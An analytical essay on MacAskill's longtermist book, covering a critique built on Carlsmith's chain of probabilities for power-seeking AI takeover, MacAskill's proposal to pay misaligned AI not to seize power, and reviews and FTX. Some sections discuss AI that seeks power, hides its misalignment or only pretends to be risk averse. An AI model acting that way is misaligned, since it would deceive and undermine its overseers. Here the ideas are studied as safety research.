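Both of MacAskill's estimates assume that AGI probably won't arrive this century. In a note to the book, he gives a 35 percent chance to stagnation and 30 percent to faster-than-exponential growth, which would mostly require AI that can do research. Lifland adds MacAskill's 3 percent for takeover and concludes that MacAskill gives such AI about a 33 percent chance of arriving by 2100. Lifland's own estimates are 80 percent for such AI by then, 35 percent for takeover and 5 percent for stagnation.

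MacAskill and Lifland's disagreement about AI's arrival explains most of the gap between their stagnation estimates but little of the gap between their takeover estimates. On MacAskill's numbers, if such AI arrives, it takes over in 3 ÷ 33 = 9 percent of cases, and if it doesn't, growth stalls in 35 ÷ 67 = 52 percent. Raising the chance of its arrival to 80 percent, and changing nothing else, cuts stagnation from 35 percent to about 10, close to Lifland's 5, but raises takeover only from 3 percent to about 7. The rest of the difference from Lifland's 35 percent for takeover comes from his view that aligning AI is very difficult.

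He reaches that number with a chain of six steps from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Each step's probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Lifland's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 people can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that makes plans, understands its situation and beats humans at tasks that bring power | 80% | 80% |
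| Developers have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 85% | 68% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building AI that seeks power but looks attractive to deploy | 75% | 51% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 46% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 80% | 37% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 35% |

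For the third step, Lifland compares humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. His main hope is that weaker AI systems will help researchers work out how to align stronger ones. For the fifth step, he thinks few systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to take over. He also doesn't share MacAskill's comfort that civilisation would continue, because he is at least 95 percent sure that a misaligned AI's civilisation would be bad.

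On stagnation, Lifland argues that fields such as deep learning make new, easy discoveries possible, and that GDP misses much of the internet's benefit to researchers. He adds that countries facing stagnation might turn to human cloning or genetic enhancement. He thinks MacAskill overestimates the extinction risk from stagnation roughly tenfold, and that the book therefore gives readers a mistaken sense of longtermist priorities. Kelsey Piper, in Asterisk's *review what we owe the future*, also thinks we can influence the long-term future, but not in the ways the book describes.

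Lifland belongs to Samotsvety, a group that the longtermism newsletter Future Matters called "seasoned forecasters". The group together estimated a 25 percent chance of misaligned takeover by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. Five of its members, including Lifland, put the chance of stagnation at 5 percent. These estimates are not independent checks, because Lifland contributed to both and the forecasters had discussed Carlsmith's report together. Carlsmith first put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. Two of his reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, gave 65 percent and more than 77 percent respectively.

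MacAskill replied under the critique, calling it "an excellent example of constructive critical engagement" but saying he was too overloaded to engage fully. He did not defend the numbers there. Elsewhere he wrote that he, like most people working on existential risk, thinks AI accounts for the large majority of that risk.

Multiplying guesses this way shows where two people disagree, and the product can't exceed the lowest guess. But small errors build up. Lowering each of Lifland's six probabilities by five points reduces the total from 35 to 24 percent, and raising each by five increases it to 49. Soares thinks such chains give estimates that are too low, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain and because a single chain leaves out other routes to the same disaster. A reader of the critique replied that errors can equally push the result up, since one mistaken belief about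 how powerful AI will be would inflate several steps at once. Lifland's first version gave 44 percent because he had left out a factor of 0.8, which neither he nor his early readers noticed. He said he could end up anywhere between 10 and 90 percent after more thought. His 35 percent is therefore poor evidence about the true risk, though it is a good reason to believe that a well-informed person could reject MacAskill's 3 percent.

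### MacAskill's later forecasts

By 2025 MacAskill had changed his mind about the assumption behind both estimates. He told 80,000 Hours that he took "really quite seriously" the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. In an informal comparison he had kept up for years, forecasts based on the mechanisms driving change had done better on Covid, solar power and AI than forecasts that expected long-run trends to continue. He admitted that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, mostly did not share his new view.

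He now expects AI to bring at least a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. Human research effort grows by 4 or 5 percent a year. He estimates that better methods make each of the two main stages of training an AI model about three times as efficient every year, for a combined gain of nearly ten times. Once AI does most of the research, the supply of researchers will grow at roughly AI's pace. To illustrate this, he imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day, but people would think and decide no faster than before.

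The worry behind the stagnation argument still applies in this new picture. Tom Davidson, a cofounder of Forethought, thinks there is only a 50% chance that AI improving its own software will start a self-sustaining loop. If doubling the research effort makes the software only one and a half times as good, each round of improvement is weaker than the last and the burst fades. MacAskill is more confident about a later stage, in which robots build factories that make more robots and chips, because two factories produce twice as much as one. He now expects progress to be too fast and recommends slowing it down, whereas in 2022 he counted stagnation as a reason to speed it up.

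Much of his evidence came from AI. He told 80,000 Hours that models were doing fairly well on benchmarks built to test machine-learning research, and that automating AI research was "in sight". Investment was also growing fast enough to take AI from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one. This shift can happen only once, so he expected unusually large progress in the next five to ten years. He allowed that AI able to do everything a human scientist does might still be far off, or that countries might hold AI back, as they have with human cloning. But he thought pressure would grow during any such delay.

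The one-in-three forecast of stagnation depended on a good chance that AI would not learn to do research before 2100, so it looks much too high on his new view. The change affects the takeover estimate less directly, because takeover also depends on whether such systems seek power. If AI of this kind is almost certain this century, and MacAskill's old 9 percent chance of takeover given such AI still applies, his overall estimate rises from 3 percent to about 9 percent.

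### Paying AI not to seize power

MacAskill's 2026 proposals concern AI that is misaligned but not yet strong enough to be sure of taking over. An AI with an even chance of success might prefer a guaranteed payment. He told 80,000 Hours that rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because people there have a lot to lose. Developers could pay an AI to reveal that it is misaligned, to expose other misaligned systems, or to do work it would otherwise refuse.

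Such deals rarely work with an AI that values every dollar equally. MacAskill supposes a world economy worth roughly a quadrillion dollars, so an even chance of controlling it would be worth $500 trillion to such an AI. He therefore wants developers to train AI to be risk averse, valuing each extra dollar less than the last. He favours constant absolute risk aversion, in which an AI's attitude to a given bet doesn't depend on how rich it is.

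One such rule gives *x* dollars a value of 1 − e^(−x/k), where *k* sets the scale. If *k* is $1 billion, the AI would accept a guaranteed payment about $500 short of $1 million in place of an even chance of $2 million, so it would behave almost normally in everyday business. But no sum can be worth more than 1, so an even chance at the whole world economy is worth 0.5, the same as a guaranteed $693 million.

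The AI also has to believe that it will be paid. If it thinks the promise has a 60 percent chance of being kept, the price rises to about $1.8 billion, and at 50 percent or below no payment is enough. It has good reason to doubt the promise, because it can't sue and companies routinely test AI in invented situations. MacAskill suggests a non-profit whose legal purpose is to honour these deals, run by well-known people whose public statements would be hard to fake. Companies could also promise never to lie to an AI after using a particular password, though models are bad at keeping secrets.

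Training might produce an AI that only pretends to be risk averse. The AI might also lose the trait as it keeps learning, or be outcompeted by systems that value every dollar equally and so gather more power. MacAskill takes these problems seriously, but he gives little weight to the objection that we shouldn't negotiate with terrorists, since these would be "terrorists that we created through our own incompetence". The plan also needs AI to progress slowly enough, because an AI that went from below human level to overwhelming superiority in a few weeks would hardly ever be in a position where accepting a deal made sense.

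## Objections in the interview and the book's reception

Wiblin asks MacAskill which arguments against longtermism he still finds plausible. MacAskill starts with nihilism, the view that nothing matters, but they set it aside because it gives nobody a reason to do anything. The argument that troubles him most is that we may be badly wrong about what matters.

### Mill's coal

Many of the ideas behind longtermism are recent. Probability theory dates from the 17th century, and population ethics became a field only in the 1980s. In 2010, people worried about existential risk still ranked nanotechnology among the top dangers. MacAskill thinks people in a hundred years may find today's priorities as confused as we find those of the 19th century.

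His example is John Stuart Mill, who told Parliament that posterity matters because our projects get their meaning from the people who will benefit from them. Mill and his colleagues concluded that Britain should leave coal in the ground so that later generations would have energy, but they greatly underestimated how much coal there was. Wiblin adds that if they had succeeded, they might have slowed the Industrial Revolution and made us worse off. MacAskill agrees, and he worries about a modern equivalent in which talk about the power of AI encourages people to build it sooner.

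His response is what he calls "robust effective altruism", which means choosing actions that look good from many perspectives, even if no calculation ranks them first. He told 80,000 Hours that clean energy has six benefits. It reduces air pollution from fossil fuels, which kills about 3.5 million people a year, and it limits climate change. It speeds up innovation and makes energy cheaper in poor countries. It deprives authoritarian governments of the oil and gas income that lets them ignore their citizens. It also saves coal that survivors of a global catastrophe might need to industrialise again, which is a better argument for Mill's policy than the original one. MacAskill's other examples are preventing war and building a community of altruistic people who change their minds when the evidence changes.

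This is good advice for someone who can't decide between views they already know. It gives less protection against a consideration that nobody has thought of, which was Mill's problem. A Victorian could have defended saving coal on several grounds, including thrift and fairness to one's descendants. One of MacAskill's six benefits has also become less certain. He considered and rejected the argument that technology is outrunning society's wisdom, but by 2025 he had much the same worry about AI.

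Robustness also makes longtermism less distinctive. Plant argues that if longtermists focus on things that already seem good, such as preventing wars and pandemics, their priorities will hardly differ from anyone else's. This approach lets MacAskill avoid Mill's mistake, but he then has trouble explaining what is revolutionary about his view.

### No feedback from the far future

Wiblin suggests that longtermists are "floundering around in the dark" because they can't see the results of their work. People who try to prevent a nuclear war never learn whether they succeeded, let alone what difference it made ten thousand years later, while people who treat cancer find out whether their patients recover. MacAskill calls this a great objection.

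His first reply is that everyone has the same problem. A charity that distributes bed nets can measure whether they prevent malaria, but saving a life also has countless later consequences that nobody can measure. The claim that those consequences cancel out is itself bold. City Journal's reviewer, who is sympathetic to the book, likewise answers that unpredictability is a problem for almost every moral and political project.

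The reply works only against someone who already judges actions by their effects on the distant future. A donor who buys nets to protect children alive now gets feedback on whether she is succeeding. In her Asterisk review, *What We Owe The Future*, Kelsey Piper reports that effective altruists who work on clean water or cash transfers almost never deny that future people matter, but doubt that anyone can predictably help them. She adds that even living people are hard to help. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has spent more than a decade studying the value of deworming children, and its estimate is only a little more precise than when it began.

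MacAskill's second reply is that trying to achieve something usually makes it more likely. Efforts to improve the long-term future might do nothing on average, do harm, or do a little good. If they do nothing on average, it doesn't matter what we choose, so we can ignore that case. He thinks well-meaning people who reason carefully are more likely to help than to harm, and he cites the success of forecasters as evidence that such reasoning tends to reach true conclusions.

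But Mill meant well and reasoned carefully. If a longtermist project has a 55 percent chance of doing good and a 45 percent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. With thousands of future people for each living one, a tenth may be plenty. But if the chance of doing good is 50.01 percent, only a five-thousandth is left, and nobody can tell the two cases apart by argument alone. MacAskill's reply is more convincing for work with a goal that people can check within a few years. Researchers can find out in that time whether a lamp kills viruses in a room, but not whether a change in today's values will last.

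Plant looks for a historical precedent but finds none. He says that even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, that is a magnificent achievement, but 300 years is short in a book about the next million. MacAskill answers that AGI makes our time different. Plant replies that people always think their own time is special, and that MacAskill himself has argued in an academic paper against the idea that we live at the most influential point in history.

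### Tiny chances of vast value

If the value at stake is large enough, even a minute chance of securing it has a higher expected value than saving a life for certain. MacAskill tells Wiblin he finds it very intuitive that we should save the life. But he says philosophers have proved that any decision theory with that implication also has some other consequence that is just as hard to accept.

He thinks we can live with this because the actual risks are not tiny. He puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes human extinction this century at about 0.5 percent, roughly his chance of dying in a car crash. He wears a seatbelt even for a one-mile drive, where the chance of death is about one in 300 million. An unnamed person in a position of power once told him that a 5 percent chance of catastrophe was too small to bother with, and he asked whether that person took out insurance.

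The seatbelt comparison can mislead because 0.5 percent is the whole risk, and one person can remove only a small part of it. MacAskill responds by considering the group. If a climate movement has a 10 percent chance of changing policy and you are a thousandth of it, you can credit yourself with a one in 10,000 chance. He says it would be strange if the movement were right to protest but every protester were wrong to take part.

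That seems correct, but the probabilities that let MacAskill avoid the paradox are also high enough to make longtermism less necessary. Suppose that $10 billion would cut the pandemic risk from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. With 8 billion people alive, the programme would save 8 million of them in expectation, at $1,250 each, and nobody has to count future people to think that worth funding. Wiblin put this objection to MacAskill about AI, and Scott Alexander extends it to pandemics in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, writing that such risks might kill "you and everyone you know".

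Setiya describes a case where longtermism does make a difference. In the extract that The Daily Eudemon reposted, he imagines a choice between saving a million lives today and reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8 trillion future lives at stake, the second option saves 8 million in expectation, so a utilitarian would let the million people die. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that one in a million is not small enough to raise the paradox, so he can't dismiss the example for relying on a tiny probability. He could give living people extra weight, but each would have to count for more than eight future people, or for millions on his larger estimates of the future's size.

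### How much to sacrifice, and by what means

Wiblin asks whether the present generation should impoverish itself if that would make the future even slightly better. MacAskill again answers that, in practice, present spending is far too small for the question to arise.

MacAskill has no theoretical answer to how much we should sacrifice for future people. He compares the problem to Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give to the very poor until giving more would hurt them as much as it helps the recipients. Even if you valued yourself three times as much as a stranger, you would still have to give until you had only three times the income of the world's poorest people, or about $2,100 a year, assuming a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Discounting doesn't help either, because any constant rate above zero, such as Posner's, gives the far future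 almost no weight, and a rate of zero leaves the full demand in place. Wiblin suggests reserving a fixed share of our resources, perhaps a third, for helping others. MacAskill asks what we should do if one more percent would save the whole future from becoming a dystopia. He ends up sympathetic to the view that, in principle, we should do as much good as we can.

That admission matters because Reich and Manuali, in *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review for the journal *Democracy*, argue that the book presents a mild longtermism for public relations reasons and hides the radical version. They quote a 2019 draft in which Greaves and MacAskill wrote that we can often ignore all of an action's effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. The two philosophers later removed the passage, and MacAskill told a reporter that they were afraid it would mislead readers. Reich and Manuali also cite a 2019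 post in which MacAskill preferred the weaker definition of longtermism partly because the public would find it attractive.

Deceit is too strong a word, since MacAskill had already argued for the strong view in public, and Reich and Manuali acknowledge that he doesn't disavow it. But they are right that he chose the definition partly for its appeal, and the interview shows that his limits on sacrifice are practical. Neither the book nor the podcast explains what longtermism would require of a society that took it seriously.

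MacAskill is firmer on whether good ends justify harmful means. He divides his confidence between consequentialism, on which only outcomes matter, and moral theories that forbid some acts even when they would produce more good. Killing one person to save two is mildly preferable under consequentialism but seriously wrong under the other theories, so he thinks the best compromise is to refuse. He also argues from experience that people who do terrible things for a greater good usually fail to achieve it. For instance, animal rights extremists who posted bombs to politicians badly damaged their own cause.

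The compromise is weakest when the stakes are very high, which is when longtermists most need it. MacAskill says that sacrificing one person might be right if a billion were at stake, and longtermists regularly discuss far higher stakes. His argument from experience is better because it gets no weaker as the stakes rise. Someone who believes that a crime would save trillions of lives is much more likely to be mistaken than right.

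In *How to neglect the long term*, Hayden Wilkinson offers another way to limit the problem. He notes that longtermism doesn't conflict with ordinary rules against harming people if it applies only to charitable donations and other altruistic efforts. This also answers critics who think rejecting utilitarianism is enough to refute longtermism.

### The launch

MacAskill began promoting the book months before it came out. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, he asked effective altruists to pre-order it because these orders count towards first-week sales, and so towards the *New York Times* bestseller list. He feared that booksellers would otherwise treat it as "just another philosophy book" and stock too few copies, as had happened with *Superintelligence*. He wanted the publicity to spread longtermism among journalists, philanthropists and policymakers, and he hoped the book would do for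 future generations what Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animals.

The publicity campaign succeeded, and the book entered the bestseller list. *The New Yorker* profiled MacAskill, *Time* put the movement on its cover, and Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter. Crary (2023), a philosopher critical of longtermism, describes most of the coverage as positive. Alexander, who had pre-ordered a copy because the movement's leaders asked everyone to, joked on Astral Codex Ten that if books exist to justify publicity campaigns, MacAskill is the greatest English writer since Shakespeare. The bestseller listing is good evidence that the movement had money and was well organised, but weaker evidence that people outside it found the argument convincing.

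### The reviews

Oliver Burkeman wrote in *The Guardian* that *What We Owe the Future* was the most inspiring book on ethical living he had ever read. Kirkus Reviews (2022) praised its "expansive ideas" and called it a bracing exhortation to do right by people in centuries to come. Both reviewers responded mainly to the book's moral appeal, while philosophers were more interested in whether its argument holds.

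Setiya mainly objects to the claim that the world loses something when happy people never come to exist. He thinks a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of humanity would be almost as bad as extinction, whereas MacAskill thinks extinction would be far worse. Setiya argues that we should welcome people once they exist, but that we don't have to think beforehand that creating them would improve the world. The philosopher Katie Steele replies, as MacAskill did in the interview, that longtermism doesn't depend on the claim Setiya disputes. She argues that even people who are neutral about creating happy lives have reasons to care about the long term.

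Alexander objects to what the premise implies. The argument starts with 5 billion people whose happiness is 100 on a scale where zero is neutral. Adding 5 billion people at 80 harms nobody. Moving everyone to 95 is then fairer and raises the average from 90. Repeating these steps often enough leads to a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, and MacAskill joined 28 others in a public statement that implying it is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Alexander would rather keep the original 5 billion and refuse the first step, which he admits is "anti-intellectual". His refusal doesn't refute the argument, but MacAskill is poorly placed to criticize it, because he concedes that decision theory has no good answer to tiny probabilities and himself declines to follow expected value all the way in those cases.

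Plant's most original objection, published in August 2023, is that the three premises don't imply the conclusion. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, but it doesn't follow that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. MacAskill could answer that future people, unlike philosophers, may outnumber us by thousands to one. He would still need to show that helping future people compares well with fighting global poverty, for example, and Plant is right that the book contains no such comparison. A grant from the Forethought Foundation, which MacAskill directed, helped fund Plant's work on the review.

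Piper shares MacAskill's view of the stakes but finds his priorities unusual within his own movement. Most longtermists who work on AI fear that developers won't be able to give AI systems the goals they intend. MacAskill thinks developers are more likely to succeed and give AI the narrow values of the 21st century. If Piper is right, improving human values now does little for the long term, because a misaligned AI would ignore them. Lifland's forecasts also support Piper's view. Piper adds that the book lacks any sense of fear, whereas "most longtermists are scared."

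MacAskill answered some of these objections in replies to readers after publication. He had aimed the chapters on shaping the future at people who think the whole idea is crazy, and he said that ranking the priorities would have taken several more books, including one on AI risk alone. He said he was less worried about AI than many colleagues because he trusted society to be cautious, expected AI to help with safety research, and had not seen a convincing argument that alignment is extremely hard. His replies explain what he left out, but they don't help a newcomer who took the book as a guide to what most longtermists believe.

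The hostile reviews varied in quality. Émile Torres, writing in *Salon*, called longtermism quasi-religious and asked whose future MacAskill had in mind, mentioning indigenous peoples, Muslims and the Global South. That is a fair question for anyone who hopes to shape the world's values, though MacAskill's fear of locking in present Western values partly answers it. Barton Swaim, in *The Wall Street Journal*, mocked a "35-year-old lifelong campus-dweller" for pronouncing on the next million years. MacAskill's age is irrelevant, which leaves the objection that the future is unpredictable. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in *Why I Am Not an Effective Altruist* that the movement rests on utilitarian reasoning with monstrous conclusions, and that its members avoid those conclusions by diluting the utilitarianism. MacAskill does dilute it, and says he does so because he isn't certain it is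 true.

He told readers that Setiya's review was well worth engaging with, but that it is often best to ignore criticism that clearly misrepresents its target. One reader asked who the misrepresentation would be clear to, since outsiders would see only the attack and no reply.

### FTX

The Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, got its money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In the interview, MacAskill says of the far-ultraviolet lamps that "we're going to fund this a lot". MacAskill and the rest of the fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, less than three months after the interview. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

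On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed them and abandoned the principles of effective altruism. MacAskill said he was enraged at Bankman-Fried and ashamed of having been taken in. He also pointed to passages in *What We Owe the Future* where he had warned against doing harm for the sake of good consequences.

The collapse of FTX changed how reviewers introduced MacAskill. Before it, Setiya listed Bankman-Fried among the movement's prominent billionaires. Reich and Manuali later wrote that MacAskill had until recently belonged to the core team of a "fallen crypto billionaire's" fund. But their case against the book rests on what MacAskill wrote in 2019, and it would be just as strong if FTX had survived. A donor's fraud is not evidence about whether future people matter or how likely an engineered pandemic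 is.

It does bear on two things the men said in August. Wiblin claimed that it is very hard to find anyone who advocates harmful acts for the sake of good consequences, even among people whose philosophy might imply it. Bankman-Fried had not publicly advocated fraud, but he had shown how far he would follow expected value. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything, and keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried was willing to. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 percent, yet after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. His answer shows that a major funder of longtermism accepted the kind of gamble that MacAskill says we never face in practice, though it doesn't prove that Bankman-Fried ran FTX on the same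 principle.

MacAskill had also called the growth of effective altruism robustly good, provided the community stayed honest and concerned for truth. FTX is evidence that this condition is hard for insiders to check, since he had known Bankman-Fried for about a decade and still trusted him.
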